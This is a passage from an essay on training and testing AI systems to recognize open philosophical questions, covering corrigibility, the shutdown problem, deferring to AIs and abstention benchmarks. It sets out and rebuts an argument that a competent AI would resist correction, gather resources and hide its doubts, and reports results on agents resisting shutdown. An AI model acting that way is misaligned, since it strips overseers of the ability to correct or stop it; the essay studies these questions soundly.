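5. A competent AI should apparently do the same for itself, instead of simply serving humans.

If this is right, training an AI to be more aligned could make it worse at philosophy. It might adopt an extreme form of moral anti-realism because that view makes obedience seem safe, or claim to be uncertain without ever doubting its own values. It might also learn to hide its doubts. Dai described this as a recent thought and was still unsure how much it should change his mind.

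The first three steps look sound. The fifth doesn't follow from uncertainty alone, because the AI should also give weight to views on which taking power from people is gravely wrong. If it gathers resources for itself, other people may no longer be able to use them, so preserving its own options could destroy theirs. An AI that doubts its own values also has a reason to remain correctable.

A commenter on Dai's argument suggested dividing the work among different systems. One could research philosophy without a sense of itself as an agent. Another could use that research to plan on behalf of people or institutions. Others could follow instructions without trying to be good at philosophy. The commenter wasn't sure whether the conflict would remain after this division.

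Separating the AI system that does philosophical research from the one that plans might considerably reduce the conflict between philosophical ability and obedience, since the research system's doubts about obedience would appear in a report without affecting its conduct. But systems that follow instructions still need some philosophical ability to interpret words such as "honest". The planning system would read the research and might conclude that it should stop taking orders. Companies may also prefer to build a single agent that can do everything.

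### Accepting correction without moral certainty

An AI could accept correction because it might be wrong. Suppose resisting would gain 1 unit if the AI's values are better than people's and lose 10 if they are worse, because nobody could then undo its mistakes. Then it should resist only if it is more than 10/11 (about 91%) sure that its values are better. The weakness of this reason for accepting correction is that the AI might reflect until it was 95% sure and then stop cooperating.

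An AI might be sure for bad reasons that its values are better than people's. A training method might produce 100 AIs that are each 99% sure of this, when 20 of them are wrong. An AI that knows these numbers and can't tell which group it is in should be only 80% sure, however convincing its arguments seem. It should then accept correction. This is a good argument for an AI with good values, but the 20 with bad values might not care about it, and they are the ones people most need to correct.

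Developers might instead try to build an AI whose goals don't make it resist shutdown. *The shutdown problem* (2024) gives three theorems suggesting that this is difficult. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to stop their shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also gives a negative result for agents that simply maximize expected reward. In its model, an agent that is shut down earns no reward from then on, but it still earns a positive reward in states that people consider catastrophic.

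Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, developers might have to verify only one small part of the program, not the AI's entire picture of human values. Shutdown would then depend less on the AI's moral conclusions, though Carey describes difficulties with simple ways of doing this in a system that learns values.

People can also keep commitments without being certain of the moral theory behind them. A civil servant may carry out the lawful policies of a government she voted against, even while she wonders whether democracy is the best system. An AI could have a similarly stable commitment not to resist correction. That commitment would still need some limits, because an AI that did whatever its controllers said would help a tyrant.

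A narrower commitment avoids some of this danger. The AI could let the responsible people stop or change it, while remaining free to refuse tasks it considers seriously wrong. The adviser might decline to draft a charter that allowed slavery, explain why, and still let the council switch it off. A bad council could then replace it with a more obedient system, so the residents aren't completely protected. But the adviser doesn't have to be certain that the council is right.

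### When people defer to AIs

People may increasingly defer to AIs as well. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) considers what would happen if AIs did virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing serious risks and making strategic decisions. It argues that competition will increasingly disadvantage people who keep making every decision themselves. If developers must hand over quickly, it recommends using AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires, because more capable systems may be harder to align and control.

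AIs in this role would need good judgement about questions where feedback is poor or nonexistent, including philosophical ones. They would also have to remain corrigible. People would still make the long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space.

The plan depends partly on what Redwood Research calls a "Basin of Good Deference". The first AIs would only need to be wise and aligned enough to make the next generation better, which would do the same for the one after that. This might solve the problem of the two copies that couldn't work out how to begin, but only if the first AIs can recognize an improvement. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but is unsure how hard it would be to reach.

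Redwood Research guesses that, if the start goes well, AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with perhaps a month's lead over competing projects and other dangers. The discussion mostly sets aside AIs that secretly scheme against people. Redwood Research also says that deferring in a rush would be hugely risky and that buying more time would be much better.

Reserving decisions about values for people may also be hard. An AI that decides how quickly to develop its successors has to weigh present dangers against future benefits, which is partly a moral judgement. If the settlement lets its adviser manage growth but keeps the choice of charter for itself, the adviser could let the population pass 20,000 and leave the council with only one charter to choose. The council should also keep control of interim decisions that would remove one of its options.

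People can defer to AIs on some tasks and keep doing others themselves. The council could trust the adviser's population forecasts, which it can check against later censuses, before trusting its views on population ethics. But a good forecasting record is only weak evidence of good moral judgement. Hills's concern also applies here, because a council that adopted the adviser's moral verdicts without understanding them couldn't explain them to residents or notice when the adviser misapplied them.

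Deference can also go wrong when two parties defer to each other. Suppose a council asks its adviser what the council should value, and the adviser then asks the council to approve a charter based on the answer. The council may only be repeating what the adviser told it, even though its approval looks like an independent check. The members could preserve some independence by writing down their own verdicts and reasons before they hear the adviser's.

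## Whether this skill is easier to train and check than right answers

The council needs to tell an adviser that handles open questions well from one that merely sounds careful. Developers can train an AI on arithmetic because they can check its answers, but nobody can check whether it chose the right charter. It might be easier to train an AI to recognize that the choice is an open question than to choose correctly. Dai makes a similar point in his comment on Carlsmith's essay, where he says that AIs' failure to realize that they are bad at philosophy "may be somewhat easier to fix" than their being bad at it.

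Dai doesn't say why. An argument for the wider claim could go like this:

1. Experts can label a question as open without knowing its answer.
2. People can test an AI's judgements for consistency without an answer key.
3. An AI can practise on questions whose answers its trainers know but withhold.
4. What it learns from this practice carries over to philosophy.
5. Therefore, developers can train and check this skill more easily than they can train and check right answers.

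### Experts as a source of labels

The PhilPapers survey is an obvious source of labels. In it, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers for their views on questions such as free will and the existence of God. Philosophers could accept an answer or lean towards it, or they could say that they were undecided, that the question was too unclear to answer, or that there was no fact of the matter. These last three options roughly match suspended judgement, confusion and indeterminacy.

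A survey of philosophers records what they dispute, which can differ from what is open. Philosophers might split evenly on two questions, yet all be certain of their answer to one and only lean towards an answer to the other. They can also agree on a question that is still open. A survey in 1960 might have found wide agreement that knowledge is justified true belief, three years before Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples.

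Disagreement among experts still gives each of them some reason to doubt their own answer. If a question has one right answer and experts are evenly split between two, at least half of them are wrong. This evidence is weaker when the experts are not a fair sample. Philosophers who specialize in religion are much more likely than their colleagues to believe in God, perhaps because they know the arguments better or because believers are more likely to choose the subject.

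Asking the experts directly whether the available reasons justify settling on an answer would be better, but they would often disagree about that too. Bentham's Bulldog would presumably label the average view as settled and false, whereas the council's adviser gave it a credence of 0.4. So the premise is true of many questions, but the labels will be least reliable near the boundary between settled and open questions, where an AI most needs them.

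### Identifying a hard choice without resolving it

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives some support to the idea that spotting a difficulty is easier than overcoming it. Wang calls a choice hard when its options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and looking after his mother. If the options were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. But the student could learn that he would be slightly more useful to the army and still have no preference.

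Wang argues that current AI agents can't identify such choices. An agent that adds up weighted scores will always find that one option is better or that the options are tied. An agent could instead use Pareto optimization, which keeps every option that no other option beats on all counts. But because the stage provides more entertainment, this would keep both "evacuate the flooded district" and "finish the festival stage", which a person can easily choose between.

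Wang proposes solving this with an agent that has several scoring models, which weigh the objectives in slightly different but permissible ways. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If their results conflict, it reports a hard choice. Here is how four such models would compare the charters, using the scores from the expected choiceworthiness example. The weights now represent acceptable ways of trading off two values, not credences.

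| Weight on total wellbeing | Charter A | Charter B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 55 | 65 | B |
| 0.55 | 59.5 | 62.5 | B |
| 0.60 | 64 | 60 | A |
| 0.65 | 68.5 | 57.5 | A |

If the planners improved Charter A by 2 points on both values, the models would still be split two against two, so the choice passes the small-improvement test. But if the designers had included only the models with weights of 0.60 and 0.65, the agent would have classified the choice as easy. Someone has to make a philosophical judgement about which weights are permissible.

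In Wang's sense, an agent resolves a hard choice by deliberating until it prefers one option, which means changing its own priorities. Flipping a coin doesn't count. Wang thinks this ability is harder to build, and that it may be undesirable because people might not want AIs that revise their own goals. An adviser that defers doesn't need this ability, because it can tell the council that the choice is hard and let the members decide what they care about most.

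Wang argues for the proposal but has not tested it. It also concerns a different kind of difficulty. Experts could all be certain that two options are incommensurable, in which case the answer to "Which is better?" is "neither", and an AI that recommended ten more years of research would be making a mistake. Wang also doubts that developers could get good labels for hard choices, because people's behaviour rarely shows whether they found two options incommensurable, found them equal, or were unsure. Few people know the distinction, and relying on the experts who do would give a small group a lot of influence over everyone's AI.

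Developers also can't look for signs of hesitation inside the model. Wang points out that an even split of probability between two answers looks the same whether the model is uncertain, considers the answers equally good, or has found a hard choice.

### Consistency without an answer key

A tester can also check an AI's labels without knowing the right ones, by asking each question in two equivalent wordings. If the AI calls a question open in one wording and settled in the other, at least one of those labels is wrong. So if 20% of the pairs get conflicting labels, at least 10% of all the labels are wrong.

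A tester can also check whether an AI's judgments about what is settled are logically consistent. If an AI considers it settled that only human wellbeing matters morally, it shouldn't say that the moral importance of crickets' suffering is an open question, because the first claim implies that their suffering doesn't matter. The tester can find this conflict without a view about crickets. The check is fair only when the connection is easy to see, since a settled claim can have consequences that nobody has noticed.

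Consistency tests can help reject a bad AI adviser, but passing them shows very little about whether an AI can tell open questions from settled ones. An AI that calls every question open would pass, and so would one that calls every question settled and always gives the same answers. Training against the tests might also teach a model to recognize reworded questions and repeat its earlier answers.

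### How to reward "I don't know"

When the answers are known, there is a simple way to reward a model for admitting ignorance. Give it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*λ* for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is *q*, its expected score for answering is

*q* − *λ*(1 − *q*).

This is positive when *q* is greater than *λ*/(1 + *λ*). For answering to be worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, *λ*/(1 + *λ*) must equal *t*, so *λ* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score for answering is then (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*), which is positive exactly when *q* is above *t*.

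| Confidence required | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends stating the required confidence and the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, as some exams do. Most tests of AI use the top row of the table, where a wrong answer loses no points and guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. Of the ten popular tests the paper examined, nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

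The rule requires a marker who knows the right answer. For the charter question, nobody can say whether "Charter A is better" should earn 1 point or lose 9. Using the majority opinion of philosophers as the answer key would be worse. If 60% favoured the total view and the AI had learned this, it would earn full marks for asserting the total view with complete confidence.

The marker could instead be a philosopher picked at random. The AI would then have a 60% chance of earning the point, so it should abstain if the required confidence is 75%. The AI would only be learning how much philosophers agree, even though this result looks more sensible.

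Developers could also award a full point for "This question is open" whenever experts have labeled a question that way. But if all the training questions were open, the AI would do best by saying so every time. Similarly, if abstaining on ordinary questions earned as much as a right answer, a model could get full marks without answering any of them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for abstaining gave direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

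### Learning to use the rule

Training a model to follow the rule is harder than writing the rule down, even with an answer key. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) wanted a single model that would adjust to the level of confidence required in its instructions. Wu and colleagues had tried this before, but their model gave about the same number of wrong answers whatever level was required.

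He and colleagues trace the failure to a common training method. It samples several responses to the same question, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of a model's eight responses are wrong and the other four are "I don't know", which scores 0. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the method gives each wrong answer −1 and each abstention +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are the same. The model can't learn from these responses that the penalty has changed.

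They removed the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high confidence targets so that a few huge penalties wouldn't dominate training. Multiplying every reward at a given target by the same positive number doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. The model then did respond to its instructions. As the required confidence rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller of their two models abstained more often, up from about 19% of questions to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still below 90%, but it shows that a model can learn to be more cautious when mistakes are penalized more heavily.

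### Weak and strong philosophical competence

The questions in these experiments have answers that someone can look up, unlike philosophical questions. Some of the same skills are useful for questions in between, which have empirical answers that nobody can yet test. Weak philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about complex questions of this kind, where clearer concepts would lead to better predictions. Strong philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about all philosophical questions, including those in metaethics that seem to have no empirical answer.

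Developers can select for the weak kind by setting up small artificial problems whose answers they know, hiding the answers, and keeping whichever training methods produce the best reasoning. They could even do this for philosophical confusion. For example, they could simulate an ant colony with two big ants and record both as a single ant called Charley, as Fred does. They could then check whether a model notices what is wrong with the question "Is Charley hungry?" or just estimates Charley's appetite. They should include colonies that really do have one big ant, so that the model can't succeed by always objecting to the name.

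A system could become excellent at one such subject without being good at the others. For example, an AI might be superhuman at high-energy physics and still not understand which actions people would regard as terrible if they were better informed. Good results on several subjects that its developers had not trained it on would be more encouraging.

Even this would not show that the adviser had strong competence. Carlsmith notes that other areas where evidence is scarce, such as futurism, have partial substitutes. People can't yet check a forecast for 2040, but they can grade the forecaster on shorter-term or older predictions. Ethics has no such feedback at any time scale. Weak competence would still help an adviser forecast how the charters would turn out, and might help it notice badly formed questions, but it doesn't follow that the adviser could tell when a question in population ethics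 is settled.

### Does caution carry over?

The argument depends most on transfer, because practice on trivia or ant colonies is of little use to the council unless the skill carries over to the council's own questions. Research on transfer between questions with known answers gives mixed results.

More hopefully, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model only on mathematics and then asked it obscure factual questions. The model got very few right, but its confidence matched its accuracy much better than before this training, and about as well as in leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a system to judge the confidence of AI agents on seven sets of questions and tested it on an eighth, more complicated set. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.118,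 compared with 0.142 for the best system trained directly on the eighth set. Transfer worked best between tasks that required similar kinds of thinking.

Other results are less hopeful. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of confidence in models' internal activity. Signals learned from one set of questions transferred to similar sets, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. He and colleagues trained their model on both mathematics and factual questions, yet it did badly on a test of obscure facts. The smaller model lost only about half as many points as a model given ordinary training, apparently because it declined to answer more often. But the accuracy of the answers it gave was, on average, 38 percentage points below what the instructions required, compared with 39 for the model given ordinary training.

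This is what one would expect if a model had learned to say "I don't know" more often without learning when to say it. The contrast with the mathematics-trained model may be partly due to how researchers measured success. That model did best on measures that don't depend on its overall accuracy, such as whether it was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model can do well on that measure and still be far too confident in all its answers.

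*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite failure. The paper tests confidence thresholds that were chosen on one set of questions to keep errors below a limit, then applied to another. For two families of models, a threshold from a difficult multiple-choice test was so strict that the system answered no questions on a second test. Developers needed labeled examples from the new subject to set a usable threshold, and for one pair of subjects even these didn't help.

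This is a serious problem for philosophy, where the marked examples would have to be ones that experts had labeled. Practice in other fields was meant partly to avoid depending on those labels, but developers would still need them to check whether it had worked. None of these studies tested transfer to philosophy, and the step from trivia to population ethics is probably larger than the step between kinds of trivia.

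### A two-sided test

A test of the skill has to include settled questions. If it has 90 open questions and 10 settled ones, an AI that calls everything open gets 90% of the labels right without having learned anything. Testers can avoid rewarding this by using balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on the two groups. The AI scores 100% on the open questions and 0% on the settled ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

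The questions should also come in matched pairs. Otherwise, a model could learn that words such as "moral" and "conscious" usually appear in open questions. In each of these pairs, the subject stays the same and a small change makes the difference:

| Settled | Open |
|---|---|
| Two charters would house the same 20,000 people, and everyone would be better off under the first. Which is better for them? | One charter would house 100,000 people at a wellbeing of 2 each, and the other 20,000 people at 8. Which is better? |
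| Can a dog suffer in a way that matters morally? | Can a cricket suffer in a way that matters morally? |
| Was slavery wrong? | What is the most basic reason that slavery was wrong? |

An AI gets a pair right only if it calls the open question open, calls the settled one settled, and answers the settled one correctly. If "calling it right" on a settled question includes giving the correct answer, some possible results are:

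| Approach | Open questions right | Settled questions right | Balanced accuracy | Whole pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything open | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Answer everything, correctly where possible | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Distinguish them fairly well | 80% | 90% | 85% | 70–80% |

Someone also has to classify the AI's responses. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) used a second model to sort responses into "answer", "abstain" and "unanswerable", and told it not to try to solve the question. A similar judge wouldn't need to be good at philosophy, but it would need more categories, because "nobody knows yet", "the question is confused" and "there is no fact of the matter" call for different decisions by the council.

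Balanced accuracy treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, and often they aren't. Let *o* be the AI's credence that a question is open, *M* the harm of treating an open question as settled, and *F* the harm of treating a settled question as open. It should treat the question as open when *oM* is greater than (1 − *o*)*F*, or equivalently when

*o* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a permanent charter makes the first mistake nine times as harmful as the second, the threshold falls to 10%. Testers could state the relative harm in the instructions, as He and colleagues state a confidence target, and see which labels change. A good adviser should become more cautious about borderline questions but still say that slavery was wrong, while one that only imitates doubt might start hedging about slavery too.

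Asking for reasons would also help. *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* argues that people should prefer AIs whose careful reasoning they can check over AIs whose good intuitions they must take on trust. A model can say "This question is open" on intuition alone. If the adviser adds that the two charters differ in population size, and that the total and average views disagree only in such cases, the council can check both claims. A model could still invent its reasons after choosing the label, so testers should also change the case and see whether the label changes as those reasons imply.

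Asking the AI directly whether a question is open gives it a hint it wouldn't get in practice. The council would ask for a recommendation, not a list of unsettled questions in population ethics. So the test should hide some pairs inside ordinary tasks, such as comparing two budgets or summarizing records for a minister. Carlsmith similarly suggests collecting training examples of people who meet an unfamiliar case in the middle of a practical task and work out how to extend a concept to it. He thinks these would be more useful than the theoretical arguments in most academic papers.

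Any such test can include only questions that people have thought of, which is its greatest weakness. Dai's worry about unrecognized classes of problems, from the discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, applies here too. Philosophers in 1960 couldn't have written an item about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between boxes filled by someone who has predicted your choice, because Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. Testers could train a model on only older writing and check whether it notices problems that people discovered later. But there is much less older text to train on, and a model that noticed those problems might still miss ones that people haven't discovered yet.

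So developers could detect an adviser that doubts everything, doubts nothing, or changes its answer when a question is reworded. They would have much more trouble detecting one that handles every familiar puzzle well but fails to recognize a new one.

### The evaluation ladder

Others would rather aim for right answers. Bentham's Bulldog describes an "escalating ladder" of evaluations. Human philosophers start by grading AIs on the quality of their reasoning, without marking them down for disagreeing. Developers use the grades to produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. Developers could run the process with several models and put more trust in conclusions the models agree on.

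The plan assumes that people can recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog argues, for example, that it is easier to recognize Derek Parfit's philosophy as excellent than to match it. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter replied that this isn't at all obvious. People recognize Parfit's quality partly because other philosophers have spent decades examining his arguments. If an AI wrote a brilliant but subtly mistaken manifesto, a reader might find it persuasive and be unable to refute it.

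The mistakes could also add up. If each generation has an independent 95% chance of correctly picking a better successor, the chance that 20 generations all do so is about 36%. Later generations might correct an earlier error, but they might also have learned to reward it. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought's podcast, doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. Human evaluations don't seem safe to Dai once a superhuman system is trying hard to score well on them.

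Even a ladder that produced better reasoning at every step might not lead to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog grants that the ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. The hope is that enough skill lets people see some moral truths, much as enough skill in biology lets them see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists could check their theory against fossils and living species.

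### Carl Shulman's plan

Bentham's Bulldog finds a plan from Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, more promising. Developers would train many superintelligent AIs to form beliefs in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles. The developers would see which did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask those AIs about philosophy.

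This gives people a way to choose among methods without agreeing on any philosophical answers. But as Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, the methods that work on checkable questions may not work elsewhere. In ethics, for example, an AI might reason perfectly from bad starting intuitions. Two AIs could score the same on every forecast and then recommend different charters, because one trusted the intuition that a huge population of barely good lives is bad and the other preferred the simpler total view. The council couldn't use their forecasting records to choose between them.

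Bentham's Bulldog replied that if AIs chosen this way can't do good philosophy, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that an AI had the right answers. A commenter agreed that nobody would be sure, but saw no reason to rely on track records alone, since people can also consider how philosophy differs from forecasting and allow for the differences. A reply proposed adding philosophical cases where people are already confident of the answer. The commenter thought this was better but still incomplete, because people should also ask whether an AI's basic norms of reasoning are plausible in themselves. Somebody would also need a philosophical method for deciding which answers to label as right.

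Another commenter rejected the assumption that philosophy mainly involves thinking without new evidence. People believe that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the observable universe, though nobody can check. The commenter attributed this belief to a well-tested theory of physics, and thought moral progress also comes from experience. If so, an AI might learn more about life in a crowded settlement from living there for a few years than from thinking for a million simulated years.

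Both plans face the same problems as training an AI to recognize open questions. Shulman's plan depends on transfer from checkable subjects, and adding confident cases makes it depend on expert labels. But both plans also require the AI to do more. An adviser can recommend a provisional charter once it knows that the case for each permanent charter is too weak to justify an irreversible choice. Before recommending Charter A as the right answer, it also has to find the correct theory, if there is one, and show that the others are wrong. Wrongly recommending a provisional charter usually just delays the decision, but wrongly recommending Charter A could lead to a permanent mistake.

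The comparison is less favourable when waiting is impossible, since an AI that recognizes an open question still has to recommend something. Better philosophical reasoning would be valuable in those cases, even if nobody could verify its conclusions. The plans also need the skill they are supposed to make unnecessary. On the evaluation ladder, a grader who can't tell which of two AIs is the better philosopher has to say so, because a confident guess would carry over to every later generation.

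## How current AI systems handle open questions

No benchmark seems to test directly whether a model can recognize philosophical confusion. Researchers have measured some related skills, such as declining to answer unanswerable questions, judging moral cases, and holding back from actions an AI agent shouldn't take. In most of these tests, somebody had already decided what the right response was, so the results are only indirect evidence of how an adviser would treat the settlement charter.

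### Questions with no good answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds. A response counted as an abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty, or pointed out what was wrong with the question.

| Kind of question | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Nobody knows yet |
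| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | Leopards don't have wings |
| Stale | A question about something that changed after the model's training | The answer may be out of date |
| Subjective | A moral dilemma with no generally accepted choice | People disagree, and here are the main views |
| Underspecified context | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kg? | How much does the dog weigh? |
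| Underspecified intent | A question that depends on the country but doesn't name one | Which country do you mean? |

The models did well on questions with unknown answers and poorly on the other kinds. Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model on average, abstained on 71% of the questions where it should have, and GPT-4o on 69%. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. The models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

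The good results on questions with unknown answers are less encouraging than they look, because a date like 2050 makes it obvious that the answer isn't known. The council's request for a recommendation contains no such clue, so it looks like any other request for advice.

False-premise questions come closest to philosophical confusion. "Is Charley hungry?" has a false premise too, since it assumes that one big ant has that name. But a model can reject the question about leopards by remembering a fact about them, whereas no fact about mice would be enough to reject "Is a mouse conscious?" as confused. For that, the model would have to side with Dennett against Chalmers.

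A related test uses questions about made-up concepts. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on these is a good predictor of how it handles rare but real concepts. This suggests that such tests mainly measure how well a model detects the limits of its knowledge. An adviser could do well on them and still miss the problem with "better for everyone overall", since the phrase is familiar.

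*AbstentionBench* includes some moral dilemmas from the MoralChoice dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues treated the ambiguous ones as questions on which a model should abstain, and used a second model to classify the responses. For subjective questions, the second model was instructed to accept either "there is no single objective answer" or "the answer is not known". Those are different claims, and the council would need to know which one its adviser was making. A model that dismissed every dilemma as a matter of opinion could receive a perfect score on the ambiguous ones.

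### Reasoning without abstaining

Reasoning models are trained to write out a long series of steps before they answer, which might help them notice when a question has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from.

| Model | Average accuracy | Abstained when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| Same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
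| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| Same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Both reasoning models became more accurate but much worse at abstaining, by an average of 24 percentage points. Abstention also worsened in mathematics, where reasoning training is supposed to help most. When Kirichenko and colleagues deleted information that a problem needed, the reasoning models often invented it. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

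The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models can to some extent detect internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to say when it isn't. So at least part of the problem seems to be that the models don't use their doubts when they answer. For example, an AI adviser might write in its private notes that the charter question depends on an unsettled theory, then send the council a one-line recommendation that doesn't mention this.

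Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards are the cause, because they favour definite answers. This fits the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined a family of models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The large version abstained correctly 57% of the time after learning from example responses, 67% after learning from preferences between responses, and 66% after training that rewarded answers a program could check. The final one-point drop is in the direction they expected, but far too small to explain a drop of 24 points.

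*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also describes errors that begin earlier in training. When one of its authors asked an open-source model for his birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

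Population ethics is different because its main positions appear many times in the training text, with good arguments on each side. A model's problem with it is therefore easier to explain by rewards than by a lack of exposure to the answer. A model that has practised only on questions with checkable answers has never been rewarded for saying that a question doesn't have one.

These results come mostly from models that are now old, and not every reasoning model did badly. OpenAI's o1 abstained correctly 66% of the time, close to GPT-4o. But more reasoning can hurt newer models too. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models 6,069 pairs of images and instructions for a robot, and GPT-5.4 abstained less when it was set to reason more. Across the six models, the average abstention rate was 41.3% when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, and only 2.6% when it could refer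 to more than one object. That second failure resembles Fred's use of "Charley", though the robot can see both objects.

### More caution, little more discrimination

The most recent test covers models in use in October 2026. For *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 multiple-choice questions based on findings in Arctic research. Each question had two versions, one with the right answer among the options and one with another wrong answer in its place. Both versions included the option "I abstain from answering".

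When the right answer was available, GPT-5.6 Terra never abstained, the two Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the three Claude models between 36% and 49%, and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points) and GPT-6 Astra (11.1 points).

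GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 54%. A model that abstained every time would have scored 50%, since half the questions had no right answer to choose.

The test is a little unfair to cautious models, though. They couldn't consult the papers, and a model that lacks the information to answer has good reason to abstain on both versions. Wilcox and colleagues would count half of those abstentions as mistakes, so the small increase could reflect gaps in the models' knowledge of Arctic science as much as poor judgement.

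Even so, the results suggest that an adviser shouldn't be judged by how often it expresses doubt. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6 Astra come from the same company but are at opposite ends of the range of abstention rates, so how often a model abstains may depend a lot on its developer's choices. The council would learn more from matched pairs of questions.

### Moral judgement

In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues surveyed 28 models using MoralChoice, a dataset they built with 687 clear scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some had definite preferences even in ambiguous scenarios, and some seemed uncertain in clear ones only because their answers changed with the wording.

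The result from Scherrer and colleagues is the closest early one to a test of whether models can distinguish open moral questions from settled ones, and it was fairly encouraging. But they measured uncertainty by how a model spread its choices between two actions. If a model picks each action half the time, a user who asks once will get one of the two answers, with no indication that the question is open.

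*Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that several models have biases that can look like caution. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Unlike people, most of them also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. The biases probably came from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

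A model with these biases might advise the council against adopting a permanent charter, which would sound like a wise wish to keep options open. The council could check by asking "Should we keep the provisional charter?" and, separately, "Should we replace it?" If the model answers "no" both times, its advice isn't based on weighing the options. Philosophers' verdicts also shift with order and wording, so consistency would be difficult for both.

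Most tests of moral competence can't detect such problems, because they compare a model's verdicts with an answer key. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated language models' ethics.

| What the papers did | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Compared verdicts with a reference answer | 52 |
| Measured consistency | 28 |
| Tested how models weigh the morally relevant features of a case | 23 |
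| Asked whether verdicts were within reasonable bounds | 10 |
| Tested whether a model knows it needs more information | 3 |

Snoswell and colleagues object to the answer keys because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral problems. They also point out that nearly all the papers used short, tidy cases in which somebody had already picked out the morally relevant facts. They think picking out those facts is 99% of the task. This is a serious limitation for our purposes, because the minister's assistant has to detect any moral dilemma in the ten thousand pages it summarises, whereas these models were given one directly.

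The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, is more optimistic about what the models can already do. He distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognize and understand reasons, from behavioural competence, the disposition to act on them. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes capability from disposition. Lazar adds that someone can understand reasons badly and still be disposed to do the right thing.

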